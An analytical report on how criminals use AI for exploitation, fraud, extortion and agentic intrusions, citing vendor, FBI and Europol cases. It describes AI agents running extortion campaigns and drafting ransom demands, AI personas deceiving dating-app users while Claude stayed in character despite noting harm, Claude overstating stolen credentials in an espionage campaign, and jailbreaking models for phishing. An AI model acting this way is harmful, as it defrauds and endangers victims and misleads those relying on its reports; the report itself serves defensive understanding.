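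Some malware of this kind has probably gone unnoticed, since searches for built-in keys miss malware that receives its key later. But attackers can more simply run an AI agent on their own machines and send the victim's computer only ordinary commands, which keeps the keys and requests out of defenders' reach. Putting the model's instructions inside the malware makes most sense when devices differ too much for a fixed script and the attacker has too many victims to guide each attack by hand. PROMPTSPY's developers faced that problem with Android phones, so their program justifies the design better than PROMPTSTEAL does, although only PROMPTSTEAL has a confirmed record of use.

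## The shrinking time between a published flaw and an attack

Attackers often use an exploit to get into a victim's network. Some exploits target zero-days, while others target n-days, which are flaws that are already public and usually have a fix that many customers have yet to install.

Suppose the maker of the dental wholesaler's remote-access software publishes a fix on a Tuesday. The company has to persuade customers to install it, so its announcement also alerts attackers that anyone who hasn't is vulnerable. Attackers can also look for the flaw in the part of the program that the fix changes. The wholesaler's only IT employee wants to test the update before it interrupts the sales team, and plans to install it on Saturday. To get in through this flaw, an attacker needs a working exploit before then, so one who takes two weeks to write it is too late.

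AI mainly speeds up the attacker. Turning a fix into an exploit involves reading code, programming and trying again after errors, which is much the same work that coding models already do for malware developers. It used to take a specialist's time, so attackers had to choose which fixes to study, but agents can study many at once. AI helps the wholesaler less, because its delay comes from testing, scheduling downtime and finding every machine that runs the program.

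Attacks now often begin within days of a flaw's publication. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). An AI research agent found a serious flaw in the remote-support software BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was using it four days after publication, and five more groups were using it within a week (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

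*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes a faster case. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, published a batch of flaws in a free medical-records program on 8 November and then set up decoy copies of the program. Attacks on five of the flaws began within 24 hours.

These figures don't show that AI caused the speed, since criminals were already exploiting new flaws quickly before they had it. Not every attacker needs to move quickly, either. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploitation data, shows that people were still trying to exploit flaws published in 2017 and 2018 in the first week of September 2026.

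### The first zero-day that criminals developed with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it together against many victims at once. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Attackers still needed a valid password to use it.

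Google's analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though they did not think it was Google's own Gemini. The script had a tidy, textbook layout, many explanatory comments, and a severity score for the flaw that the model had made up. The made-up score is harder to explain without AI than the comments are, but all of these signs are evidence only about who wrote the script.

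The evidence that AI found the flaw is less direct. The flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic. Google says models are good at noticing such contradictions and conventional scanning tools tend to miss them, but a skilled person could also have noticed this one.

Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, though The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* presents the attack as stopped before it started. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that implementation errors probably also interfered with the criminals' plan.

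### Research that continues while its owners are away

Four months later, Anthropic described a group that used Claude to look for zero-days around the clock. The company calls it GTG-10007 and believes its Chinese-speaking operators live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing. The group ran its vulnerability research alongside malware development, intelligence collection and break-ins, and some of the work continued without supervision. One line of research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

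The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including retailers, energy companies and government agencies. Anthropic describes successful break-ins or thefts at three of them. The students already had some training. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The case is therefore better evidence that AI lets a small, trained team do the work of a larger one than that it lets novices carry out espionage.

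In November 2026, Google's analysts reported that attackers had automated attacks on newly fixed flaws. The analysts had found an exposed server containing data stolen from victims and a set of cooperating agents, which they named exploit_agent. The agents watched for fixes to popular web applications, wrote exploits for the flaws and ran them, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Markovic, 2026). Comments in the files were in Russian, and the stolen data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state.

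Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, calls this the first attack that AI ran from end to end, but he quotes Google as saying only that attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". The server is good evidence of what the system could do but weaker evidence of how much damage it did, because one comment labelled it a pilot and the server also held password-guessing tools, which could account for some of the stolen data.

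Google says attack tools of this kind currently give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. That may not deter a criminal who only needs to attack a website before its owner installs the fix.

### More flaws, and more of them exploited

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. According to Markovic, software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and Google recorded 141 exploited flaws over those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is an increase from about 11 a month to about 18. Woollacott (2026) notes in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that exploitation almost doubled between January and August 2026.

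Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. If Google's totals include them, zero-days account for about three of the seven extra exploited flaws each month, and n-days for the other four. This fits the analysts' view that most of the growth comes from flaws that were already public. They raise the possibility that attackers find it easier to use AI on published fixes than to search for new flaws.

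Otto reports that August had 22 exploited zero-days. A single month is weak evidence of a trend. If the 2026 average includes August, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, slightly above the 2025 level.

VulnCheck had recorded 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The total for all of 2025 was 48,150 in a separate tally. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

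Although the share stayed at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. Defenders would have had to deal with about 13 newly exploited flaws a week in 2025 and 31 a week in 2026. This is not a count of attacks, because criminals may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. But unless they now use each flaw against far fewer victims, twice as many exploited flaws means more attacks.

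Google's figure for the exploited share is much lower, at 0.23%, or one flaw in 431. The gap probably comes mostly from what each company counts as exploitation. VulnCheck lists a flaw once somebody attacks it on one of the company's decoys. It added eight flaws in the medical-records program on this basis, none of which appears in the US government's list. Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists, shows 674 flaws listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, nearly five times Google's count.

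The scoreboard's makers also warn against dividing exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now issue the official identifiers, so the number of published flaws would have grown somewhat even if nobody had searched harder. The doubling therefore overstates how many more flaws people are finding. The warning doesn't apply to Google's rise from 127 to 141, which involves no division.

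### Exploits that don't work

Many published exploits are useless. On 21 October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

By mid-August, VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups, already 87% of the number they collected in all of 2025. Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common whenever a flaw attracts attention, but the team most often rejects entries because they contain no exploit code.

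A count of published exploits thus greatly exaggerates what attackers can do. The fakes still waste the time of defenders, who have to check whether each one is real, and of criminals who copy them. They are less relevant to systems such as exploit_agent, because an agent that runs its own exploit can see whether it worked and try again, unlike a person who posts code without testing it.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

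Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic itself also reports some flaws to open-source projects and records them in a public ledger (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months into Glasswing, VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws, despite thousands of reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

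The 217 fixes amount to about 4% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had marked as disclosed. This is a fairer measure than VulnCheck's rate of below 0.6%, which compared the fixes with all 37,966 findings, because maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The 37,966 findings were also only candidates that a model produced, and outside reviewers had looked at just 6,376 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

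EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) notes that by the end of November, Anthropic was reporting confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. The jump within weeks suggests that the count had lagged behind the actual repairs. The count also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Still, almost 4,500 reported flaws had no confirmed fix.

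A model can report thousands of possible flaws, but a maintainer has to check each one and, if it is real, write and release a repair that doesn't break anything else. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities. Each successful repair is also another update that the wholesaler's IT employee has to install before attackers can study it.

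So far, attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI finds. Markovic reports that half of the flaws Google identified as probably AI-discovered would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Yet Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws had been exploited by July, no higher than VulnCheck's share for flaws in general. Four months before Google reported the server, a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

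Google expects defenders to gain in the long run. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) argues that code will become harder to exploit than ever once developers check it with AI as they write it. But deSouza, who runs Google's security products business, calls the period until software already in use is hardened a "critical window of risk".

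Researchers usually give a software maker time to prepare a fix before they publish a flaw, but it is difficult to choose how long to wait. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. A long wait gives somebody else's AI more time to find the same flaw. But if the wait is too short for an overloaded maintainer to prepare a fix, attackers learn of the flaw while users have nothing to install.

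## Using AI in fraud, data theft and extortion

To make money after using an exploit to enter a company's network, a criminal still has to find the damaging files among thousands of others, work out what the company can afford, write to its managers in good English and keep up the pressure until they pay. Fraudsters who never break into a network do similar work when they research their victims, impersonate other people and answer large numbers of messages. Language models are well suited to these tasks, which consist largely of reading and writing.

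### Researching victims and writing to them

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. Criminals used to choose between sending one generic message to a million people and researching one person to write her a convincing message. The second method works better but takes time.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could both research targets and write phishing emails to them. The study divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Of those who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient, and also 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. When a person could correct the AI's work, the rate was 56%. The system's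 research on the volunteers was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

The gap between the 12% and 54% click rates is too large to be chance, but it mainly shows that personal emails work better than generic ones. The tie between AI and the experts is weaker evidence, because with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could have been well over 20 points in either direction. A click is only the first step towards a theft. The more important result for a criminal is the lower cost, because the system didn't need an expert's time for each recipient. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

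Two later tests used different participants. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails can work but not how much AI added. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, compared the two and reported that its AI system did 31% worse than its human experts in 2023 and 24% better by March 2025. Hoxhunt benefits when customers worry about AI phishing, but the direction of the change is plausible, and models have improved a great deal since then.

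There is less evidence about criminals' own research. In August 2025, Anthropic described a member of a Russian-language forum who used Claude to analyze the logs that infostealers collect from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited into categories and profiled the victim's habits. A person could do this by reading browsing histories, but few would for thousands of victims. The member demonstrated the system on the forum, but that doesn't show that anyone lost money because of it.

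Scammers can also use AI in place of translators and native speakers. The same report describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram that helped romance scammers, who pretend to be in love with their victims and then ask for money. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered Claude for emotionally intelligent replies. It operated mostly in Chinese, while the intended victims lived in the United States, Japan and Korea. Bad grammar used to be a warning sign in such messages, but scammers can avoid it with this bot.

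### Impersonation and long conversations

Europol reports that criminals use AI to pose as bank help-desk staff and police officers, and to write scripts for workers in fraudulent call centres. Voice chatbots increasingly replace junior callers in making the first contact, then pass promising victims on to a human. Europol relies on reports from police forces and industry, and does not estimate how many calls the bots make.

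Some impersonations last for months. North Korean workers have long used false identities to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies and earn money for the state. Anthropic found that some of these workers used Claude to program and to write ordinary messages to colleagues, and seemed unable to do either without it. As with the British ransomware seller, heavy use of a model doesn't prove that the user lacked the skill. But if Anthropic is right, North Korea no longer needs to train workers for years before they apply for these jobs.

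The best measurements of automated conversation come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes a network of more than 20 dating apps. A studio in China advertised the apps as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles users saw belonged to AI personas. Users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

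If a person needs 30 seconds to read and answer a message, that many replies would take almost 20,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 250 people for those two weeks. The studio still hired real people and mixed their profiles in with the others. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which reassured users who had become suspicious. Even they wrote little themselves, because a smaller model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

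Anthropic could count the messages but had less insight into how they harmed the users, some of whom told a persona about serious illness or acute distress. In the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning sometimes mentioned the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

### Sorting stolen data and setting demands

Criminals already pay for help with reading stolen files. Europol reports that the ransomware service DragonForce will analyse these files and draft threats for affiliates. It can charge more than 20% of the ransom for this, or over $100,000 on a ransom of $500,000. The service is aimed at affiliates who attack companies with high revenues, presumably because smaller ransoms would not cover the work.

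In 2025, Anthropic caught an extortionist using Claude Code to carry out a campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. He copied their data and threatened to publish it, but didn't encrypt their files. The data included patient records, bank details and, in one case, a defence contractor's documents.

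The extortionist gave the agent a goal and a standing guide to his preferred methods. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, helped him move through the networks, chose which files to take and copied them. It then read the victim's financial records to work out a suitable demand, and wrote a ransom note that mentioned exact sums, the number of employees and the regulations the victim might have broken. Demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with a deadline of two or three days.

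The agent also drew up a plan for each victim with several ways to make money. Anthropic published a simulated example in which the victim is an organisation funded by donations. The options in the plan include extorting the organisation, selling its donor list and threatening its largest donors one by one. In a conventional gang, an analyst, an accountant and a negotiator might share this work.

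Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a whole criminal team. The number of victims supports this for the break-ins and the paperwork, but not for the income, because Anthropic did not report that anyone paid. A hospital may refuse to pay even if a model has correctly calculated what it could afford. Even the extortionist's lowest usual demand was above the median ransom that Chainalysis recorded for 2025.

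### The ShinyHunters affiliates

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who broke in with exposed access keys worked on a larger scale. They used separate tools and had different specialities, but Anthropic judged that they belonged to one operation. One French speaker collected keys with a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them for credentials that developers had left inside, and sorted the working ones into more than 100 types. He also ran a shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of where the cardholders lived.

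Another affiliate specialised in attacking companies that provide software to other companies. He reached the data of roughly 200 customers through one such provider. He then spent about 34 hours collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of that work. In other cases, the affiliates went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

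The human operators chose the goals, such as using a certain credential or finding customer data. The agents worked out how each victim's systems were organised, wrote the necessary scripts and summarised the results. The operators often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. This removes a delay that used to protect companies with unusual software, because an intruder had to spend days learning it before finding anything valuable.

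The victims included an airline with tens of millions of passenger records and a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data. The affiliates put the provider's data on a public website to force it to pay. One affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he was extorting. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so the cases don't show what the average data thief can do.

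### The market in stolen AI access

The affiliates also stole the keys their victims used to access commercial AI models. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks that the owner pays for and that appear to come from the owner.

The affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe another company and continue developing the card shop. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Another group stole keys from an AI vendor's automated testing system. The keys in all these cases belonged to Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic says the thieves did not get into its own systems.

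Many thieves sell the keys to brokers, who supply resellers. A reseller offers cheap access to a well-known model, sends its customers' requests through a stolen key and replaces the key when it stops working. Some buyers want a discount, while others live in countries where the developer doesn't offer its service. The studio behind the dating apps got its access through resellers in China.

Buyers of AI access can also become victims. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed the requests to a different model. The software it gave customers stole their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

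The market in stolen keys weakens account closure, one of the main defences against misuse. A criminal whose own account is closed loses his access and perhaps his money. If he is using a stolen key, he can switch to another when the provider cancels it, while the company it was stolen from has to repair its systems. Investigators may also suspect that company first, because the requests were made through its account.

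### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 1,008,597 complaints about events in 2025. Losses totaled $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion of that. Fake investments cost victims $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise at $3 billion. In the latter, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send a payment. Romance fraud accounted for $929 million.

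The FBI's annual report included a section on AI for the first time. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), 22,364 complaints (2% of the total) were linked to AI, with losses of $893 million (4% of the total). Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

SecureWorld describes the $893 million as a minimum, and the FBI also says it may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a well-translated email or a patient chat partner gives them little reason to suspect it. But the figure may also overstate the harm that AI caused. Some victims may have lost the same sum to a human scammer, and some complaints may mention AI because the fraudster promised profits from an AI trading program.

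The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. Investment fraud, which tends to cost victims more than other fraud, makes up about 70% of the AI-related losses but only about 40% of all losses, so the higher average isn't evidence that AI makes fraud more expensive for victims.

Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and forecasts that criminals' use of AI agents will raise the threat to "unprecedented levels". It describes such agents as a development still under way, so official figures can't yet separate growth caused by AI from growth that would have happened anyway.

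### Where fraudsters discuss AI

Fraudsters' discussions can also show where AI matters. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined nine communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026, and assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud. They then searched for 32 AI-related expressions, such as chatbot names and the word "deepfake".

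| Stage | What members discuss | Mentions of AI | Share of posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud, including false refunds | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Using all this against banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering the proceeds | 5 | 0.04% |

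Mentions rose from fewer than two a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to more than 25 a month afterwards. They still made up only 0.3% of the collection, and most came from the hacking community. The first mention in the Execution stage dates from May 2024, and the first in the Extraction stage from February 2025.

The communities for the last two stages are small, which explains part of the difference. If their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the other communities outside hacking, there would have been roughly 25 mentions instead of eight, so the shortage is real but rests on small numbers. Sundriyal and colleagues also count Identity among the stages that AI has barely touched, although forgers have an obvious use for software that makes realistic pictures, and Identity's members mention AI as often as people who discuss fraud techniques.

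Sundriyal and colleagues do not determine why the last stages contain so little about AI. AI may have little to offer there, criminals may not have adopted it yet, or people who rob banks and launder money may not discuss their methods on a public forum. The third explanation is hard to reconcile with the laundering community, where members ask each other for help, though rarely about AI, and posts attract more replies than anywhere else in the collection.

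This is probably partly because much of laundering needs no writing, and ordinary software already automates a good deal of it. Cryptomixer, for example, hid the origin of over €1.3 billion in Bitcoin from 2016 until police closed it in November 2025, according to Europol. The steps that software can't do often require a person with a bank account or a desk where somebody hands over cash.

Mentions of AI are also an unreliable measure of use, because someone may translate every message with a chatbot without bringing it up, or ask whether a chatbot can write malware and never try it. The collection ends in January 2026, before most of the cases in Anthropic's latest report. It is better evidence about where criminals first took an interest in AI than about how much they use it now.

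### When a cheap attack pays

An attack is profitable on average if its chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand recipients of a fraudulent message loses $2,000, so each message brings in $2 on average. If a person spends $5 worth of time researching the recipient and writing the message, the fraudster loses an average of $3 per message, but if a model does the same work for $0.10, the fraudster gains $1.90.

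A scammer who spent $5 on each message could still profit from people who would lose more than $5,000, or from those with a better than one in 400 chance of falling for it. Criminals have therefore long had reason to research rich or especially trusting victims by hand. Cheap automation matters most for everyone else, who used to be safe because targeting them wasn't worth the effort.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft, sets out to explain why most internet users escape harm despite poor security. A mass attack has to be profitable on average, so one that works in a few cases may still lose money. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts would yield. AI undermines this protection because a model can look for the dog's name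 at very little cost, and a thief with a stolen API key doesn't pay even that.

But the $0.10 covers only the message. The fraudster also needs an account to receive the victim's money, one that the police can't trace to him and that the bank won't freeze before he empties it. Fraudsters often use money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their accounts. In *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Florêncio and Herley argued that the supply of mules, rather than the supply of stolen passwords, limits how much thieves can take from bank accounts.

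Suppose the fraudster in the example has mules who can handle 50 payments a month, which limits his income to $100,000 before they take their share. He needs 50,000 messages to find 50 victims. These cost $250,000 by hand but only $5,000 with a model, so AI makes a losing business profitable. If he sends a million messages, he finds 1,000 victims but can still collect from only 50 of them, and the messages cost $100,000, which is his entire income.

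Competition reduces the gain further. If the method works, other fraudsters will copy it and write to the same people, who become suspicious or have no money left. Email providers also learn to block the messages. If the success rate drops from one in 1,000 to one in 25,000, the average message brings in $0.08, and even the automated attack loses money. Herley and Florêncio compared phishing to overfishing in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008) because each newcomer reduces everyone's catch. Extortionists have a similar problem because many ransomware brands compete and a smaller share of victims pays.

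Fraudsters also need many phone numbers and accounts. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who had run 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards and rented them out to other criminals. According to Europol, customers used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Operators of such SIM farms have to buy the cards in countries with lax rules and carry them across borders, where police can intercept them.

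Automation is starting to help criminals get past some of these obstacles. One group in Anthropic's report used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got the accounts through identity checks and kept them for later. In India, attackers changed business records or approval settings at financial companies so that the companies' own systems sent out the money. The attackers didn't have to persuade anyone to make a transfer, though they still needed accounts to receive the money. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) cites the government's computer emergency team, which said that AI agents had cut the time from break-in to final damage from days to a few hours. The emergency team did not disclose how much was stolen or who was behind the attacks.

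## AI agents that carry out stages of an attack

The agents in the Indian attacks probably saved so much time because an agent can start the next step of a break-in as soon as it has the result of the last one. A human intruder needs time to read the result, decide what it means and type the next command, and also has to sleep.

### How the loop changes a break-in

Suppose the intruder at the dental wholesaler gives an agent the sales manager's password and the goal of finding the customer records. The agent lists the folders her account can open and picks the shared drive, where it finds a file containing an administrator's password. It tries that password on the customer database and fails. It then tries the backup server, which accepts the password and holds a copy of the records. Each action depends on the result of the one before, so the intruder could not have scripted the whole sequence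 beforehand.

An attacker could carry out these stages by hand, but an agent keeps working while he is asleep or busy with another victim. He can also run fifty agents against fifty companies at once. When a command fails, an agent reads the error and tries something else, whereas a simple script stops. Although a model retains nothing between sessions, the software running it can save notes on what it has found, so a later session or a different person can continue the work.

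These differences matter even if none of the steps is new. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a break-in has five steps and any one method works 60% of the time at each step. An attacker who tries one method per step would complete all five at about 8% of companies. An agent that tries a second method whenever the first fails would succeed at 42%, and one that also tries a third would succeed at 72%. A person could try three methods too, but might do better to spend the extra hours on an easier victim.

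The example assumes that the second method's chances don't depend on why the first one failed. In practice, a company that has installed its updates and protected its accounts will tend to block all three. Persistence therefore helps attackers most against companies that have several weaknesses but used to escape because nobody had the patience to find the right combination.

Joining the steps also removes the pauses in which defenders could act. If the wholesaler's security software raises an alarm at six in the evening, the IT employee may not read it until eight the next morning. An intruder who does one step per evening will have made little progress by then, but an agent that needs three hours will have finished by nine the previous evening.

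### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered an operation that used Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The operation had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

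The group had built a harness that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The harness kept the work on each victim separate and saved progress over several days. Most of the tools were free programs that security testers already use. The group's own programming went into connecting them to the model.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the intrusions. People picked the targets and approved the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an exploit, using it and exploring the systems behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and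 giving approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the task.

On those figures, a person who spent ten minutes on each review could supervise six one-hour intrusions at once, or 24 four-hour ones. But Claude often overstated what it had found. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results carefully. A reviewer could read a summary in ten minutes but might not find its errors in that time. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

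The company's main evidence that the AI did a large share of the work is the pace of the requests. At the peak, the group's accounts sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than anyone can type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was reading stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

This is good evidence that nobody directed each action, but it doesn't establish a percentage. Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted, and people's share of the work depends on the measure. If the shorter human times in its two examples go with the shorter AI times, and the longer with the longer, people contributed only 3 to 5% of the hours, less than the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic assigns to them. Their share was much larger if measured by the decisions that determined who became a victim and what the group stole.

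### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers outside Anthropic objected that they could not check this account. Companies that investigate an attack often publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or digital fingerprints of their files, so that others can search their own records for them. Anthropic published none, named no victims, and gave no reasons for linking the group to China. The company has a commercial interest in the story, since its warning that AI agents can do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers" also promotes its product.

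The criticism is fair, although indicators would have settled only part of the dispute. With a list of server addresses, a bank could have checked whether the group had attacked it, but not what share of the commands came from a model rather than a person, because the best evidence of that is in Anthropic's own logs. Those logs cover only Claude, so they can't show what the group did with other models or by hand.

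During 2026, Google's investigators, the FBI and several European security agencies described real attacks in which agents carried out many steps in a row, in some cases using freely available software. These reports make it hard to doubt that agents can do this kind of work. But none of the later cases confirms the 80 to 90% figure, the number of victims or the connection to China, for which Anthropic is still the only source.

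### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Mandiant described a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which a criminal, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal credentials from other organisations. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* reports that AI agents planned, built and ran this second stage in less than six hours, and collected thousands of credentials.

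*Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) describes a criminal's system built from only a coding chatbot and written instructions, including guides prepared in advance for finding vulnerable systems and collecting credentials from them. The agents fixed their own faults and changed the internet addresses they worked from without help. Their traffic looked legitimate to outsiders because it came from the first victim's addresses.

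The six hours exclude the original break-in and probably the time it took to write the guides. "Planned" therefore slightly overstates what the agents did, since they started with a rough plan. The speed of the rest is still a serious problem for defenders. Even if the first victim had noticed the intruder within a day, which would have been fast compared with Mandiant's 2025 cases, the intruder would already have stolen thousands of other people's credentials.

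John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are faster than defenders can respond, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). This strategy suits credential theft especially well because a thief can copy a password in a moment and use it later, even after the victim has shut him out, unless someone changes the password.

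### The FBI alert on ARTEX

Riley reports that suspected Chinese spies used Gemini to design a framework that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself. They were still trying to build it when Google disabled their accounts and other assets. Since the summer of 2026, attackers have been able to download a finished framework of this kind.

ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents turns it into commands and runs them. ARTEX has no built-in model and works with whichever one the user connects.

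On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that criminals and other attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and many other organisations. In some intrusions, they gained privileged (administrator-level) access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints most of the alert, gives two examples. In one, attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In the other, attackers compromised a backup service from the software company ConnectWise and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. That number counts attempts, so it indicates how many customers attackers could target through one supplier, but not how many they harmed.

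The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding a way in through neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees. A human attacker with limited time examines the main website first and may never get to a portal that a sales team set up six years ago. An agent can examine both, and the portal is more likely to have a default password.

According to the FBI, ARTEX also allows people with minimal technical expertise to run complex attacks on several targets at once. The ConnectWise case is weak evidence for this. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Microsoft attributes it to Chinese state-backed hackers, who presumably had other means of attack.

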